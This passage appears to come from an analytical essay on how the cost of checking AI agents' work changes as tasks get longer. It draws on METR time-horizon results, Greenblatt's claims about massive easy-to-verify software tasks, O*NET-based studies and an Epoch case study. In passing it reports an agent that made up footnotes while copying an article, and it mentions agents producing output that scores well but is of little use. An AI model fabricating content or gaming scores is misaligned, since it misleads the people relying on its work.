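- The days may affect one another. Suppose that every pair of days has a 1% chance of interacting in a way that nobody can check cheaply, even if each day's work passes its own check.

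| | 1 day | 5 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent days | 91% | 63% | 21% |
| Hard-to-check days come in runs | 91% | 85% | 65% |
| Projects differ | 91% | 70% | 56% |
| Days interact | 91% | 58% | 12% |

All four versions give the same share for one-day projects. The share falls in every row, but by twenty days it ranges from 12% to 65%. Measurements of short tasks therefore can't determine the share for long ones.

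Independence is least plausible for the tasks that matter most here. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could do them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems. There, the last day's work can undermine the first day's, much as a chip can fail even when every block is correct.

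Some work, however, gets longer without becoming more varied. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, probably because a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. An agent that copies records for twenty days needs the same check as one that copies them for a day. For this kind of work, s applies once to the whole project, and the share stays at 91%.

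Even if the days are independent, the share of work that experts must read can stay the same while the share of checkable projects falls. In the original version of the model, a twenty-day project without an end-to-end checker has, on average, 18 days of work that is easy to check and two that an expert must read. A one-day project has an average of a tenth of a day to read, which is the same proportion, but most long projects need some reading. The 21% figure therefore greatly overstates the problem for a company that can send an expert straight to the right two days, but not if the expert must first understand the other 18.

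### Building the checker first

So far, g has stayed the same at every length, but people can raise it by building checkers, and they have more reason to do so for long projects. In GDPval, reviewing a piece of work took about 27% of the time needed to do it. At that rate, reading a twenty-day project would take 43 hours, so a test suite that took 40 hours to build would save time on its first use. A suite for a project that long might well take more than 40 hours to build, unless the team can reuse existing tests, as the Bun team did.

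AI can make checkers even easier to build. Agents already write tests and translate proofs into Lean. If building a checker gets easier as quickly as doing the work does, checkers will be worth building for more one-off projects. People still have to make sure that the tests or the formal statement specify the right thing.

The checkable share can also rise because companies take on more checkable work. Suppose a company completes 100 projects a year, 30 of which are easy to check. Agents then make that kind of project so cheap to do that the company completes 300 of them a year, along with the 70 others. The checkable share rises from 30% to 81% without any project becoming easier to check. But the company may not need the extra projects. Catalini and colleagues fear something similar across the whole economy, with agents producing more and more output that scores well but is of little use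 to anyone.

### Very large software tasks that are easy to check

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that length is no longer much of an obstacle for software tasks that take little effort and few resources to check and don't need new ideas. He estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, well-equipped agents could complete half of such tasks when the work would take a human somewhere between a month and several years. That is around 20 times the time horizon on METR's task suite, and he had expected about four times.

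He attributes the difference to the same loop of testing and fixing that helps agents with shorter coding tasks. Here the agent writes the tests itself and can keep improving its program until the budget runs out. Several agents can write separate sets of tests, so a mistake in any one set does less harm. Without such tests, agents often make poor decisions and don't notice.

Ease of checking therefore helps agents while they work as well as in training, and Greenblatt thinks that self-checking during work matters more. He believes agents perform much better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only their developer can check, and that the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller. If he is right, a hidden test suite is useful to a customer but does little to help an agent finish a long task.

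Greenblatt's evidence includes a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, and his own trials, in which he gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. He judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. In one project, they matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and missing features. Code quality was low in both projects. He spent one to two hours writing instructions and occasionally had to remind the agents of their priorities.

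These are one person's estimates, and he hasn't named the projects, so nobody else can check them. But MirrorCode's later results, in which agents rebuilt programs that would take an engineer weeks or months, are consistent with the lower end of his range.

AI agents can struggle even with tasks that are easy to check. In 2025, METR found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, even though benchmark tasks of all kinds are nearly always easy to score. Greenblatt also excludes software that is hard to build in small steps, such as systems that run on many computers at once. He expects much shorter horizons, of hours or days, if agents have to succeed 90% of the time, though a customer can tolerate the failures if an easy check catches them.

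He is much more cautious about other work. Not much AI research fits his description, because most of it needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about which ones to run and what they mean. On one research task that was easy to check, agents made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. He thinks agents' judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities, and that they are at least several years from matching the best human researchers at using expensive resources. Even so, he expects agents to be able to automate many weeks of well-specified safety research fairly soon.

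Greenblatt's argument shows that a very long task can still take little effort to check, but not how common such tasks are. His description of AI research suggests that they are a minority of the long tasks in his own field.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Researchers who want a broader sample of work often use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used it to test 41 language models on realistic examples of tasks that involve at least some text. The July version of the paper analyses 6,648 tasks, with 12,078 examples and over 60,000 gradings. The preliminary version from the spring mentions more than 10,000 O*NET tasks, which was the size of the wider project.

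People experienced in the work read each response and rated it from 1 to 9. A 7 meant a manager would accept the response without edits as minimally sufficient. Across all models, 60% of responses reached that standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's.

Success fell only slightly with length. Starting from a 60% success rate, tasks ten times as long had a rate about 6.6 percentage points lower. In about half of the job families, length made no statistically significant difference. Doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by about 8%, compared with about 80% in METR's suite.

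Most of the tasks took people 1 to 10 hours and were very different from METR's software tasks, which could explain much of the contrast. Grading could also contribute, because readers may miss more of the errors in a long piece of work than in a short one, which would make the success rate appear to fall less with task length than it really does. Mertens and colleagues had every response read, so their results don't show which tasks could have been checked by outcome.

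*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) comes closest to measuring checkability across the economy. It estimates how suitable each O*NET task is for reinforcement learning. Gemini 3.8 Flash, an AI model, rated almost 18,000 tasks. It first gave zero to the 43.9% that need a physical body, then rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how people can verify the result, how soon feedback arrives and how many decisions depend on earlier ones.

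Verification was among the lowest-scoring features. The model rated many tasks as lacking a clear test of success, even though a computer could do them and somebody could inspect the output. Data entry, proofreading and payroll work scored highest overall. Two other AI models produced very similar rankings of occupations, though all three could be wrong in the same way.

Scores on the eight features generally rose together, so the model probably tended to rate tasks with long chains of decisions as harder to verify. This is only weak evidence about task length, because a long chain of decisions isn't the same as many hours of work and the same AI model supplied both ratings. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also weight tasks by their importance to the job, not by the time they take, so their results don't give a share of working hours.

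Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) takes the opposite approach and looks closely at three tasks from one employee's work. In February 2026, the employee gave his own work to the agents of the time and judged whether he would use the results:

| Task | Time for a person | What went wrong | When he expects a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Several days | Many predictions differed from the original's | Late 2027 |
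| Write an article from supplied data | Not stated | Errors and stilted writing remained after about 40 comments | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | About 2 hours | The agent made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The website would take a person several days, but it was easy to check against the original, and he expects agents to manage it first. The article had no original to check against, so he had to read it closely and comment on it twice before deciding he would rather start again. The copying job was short and easy to check, but agents failed at it because they were bad at operating a web browser. The kind of task mattered more than its length here, though three tasks chosen by one person can't establish a trend.

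None of these researchers measured what share of tasks people can check cheaply at each length. Combining the two O*NET studies could give a rough first answer, since one has workers' estimates of how long thousands of tasks take and the other has AI ratings of how easy tasks are to verify. People would have to check a sample of the AI ratings, and there would be little data on tasks longer than a day or two. To cover projects that last weeks, a company would have to record, for every project it gives an agent, how long a person would have needed, whether a cheap check existed and how many hours experts spent reading the result.
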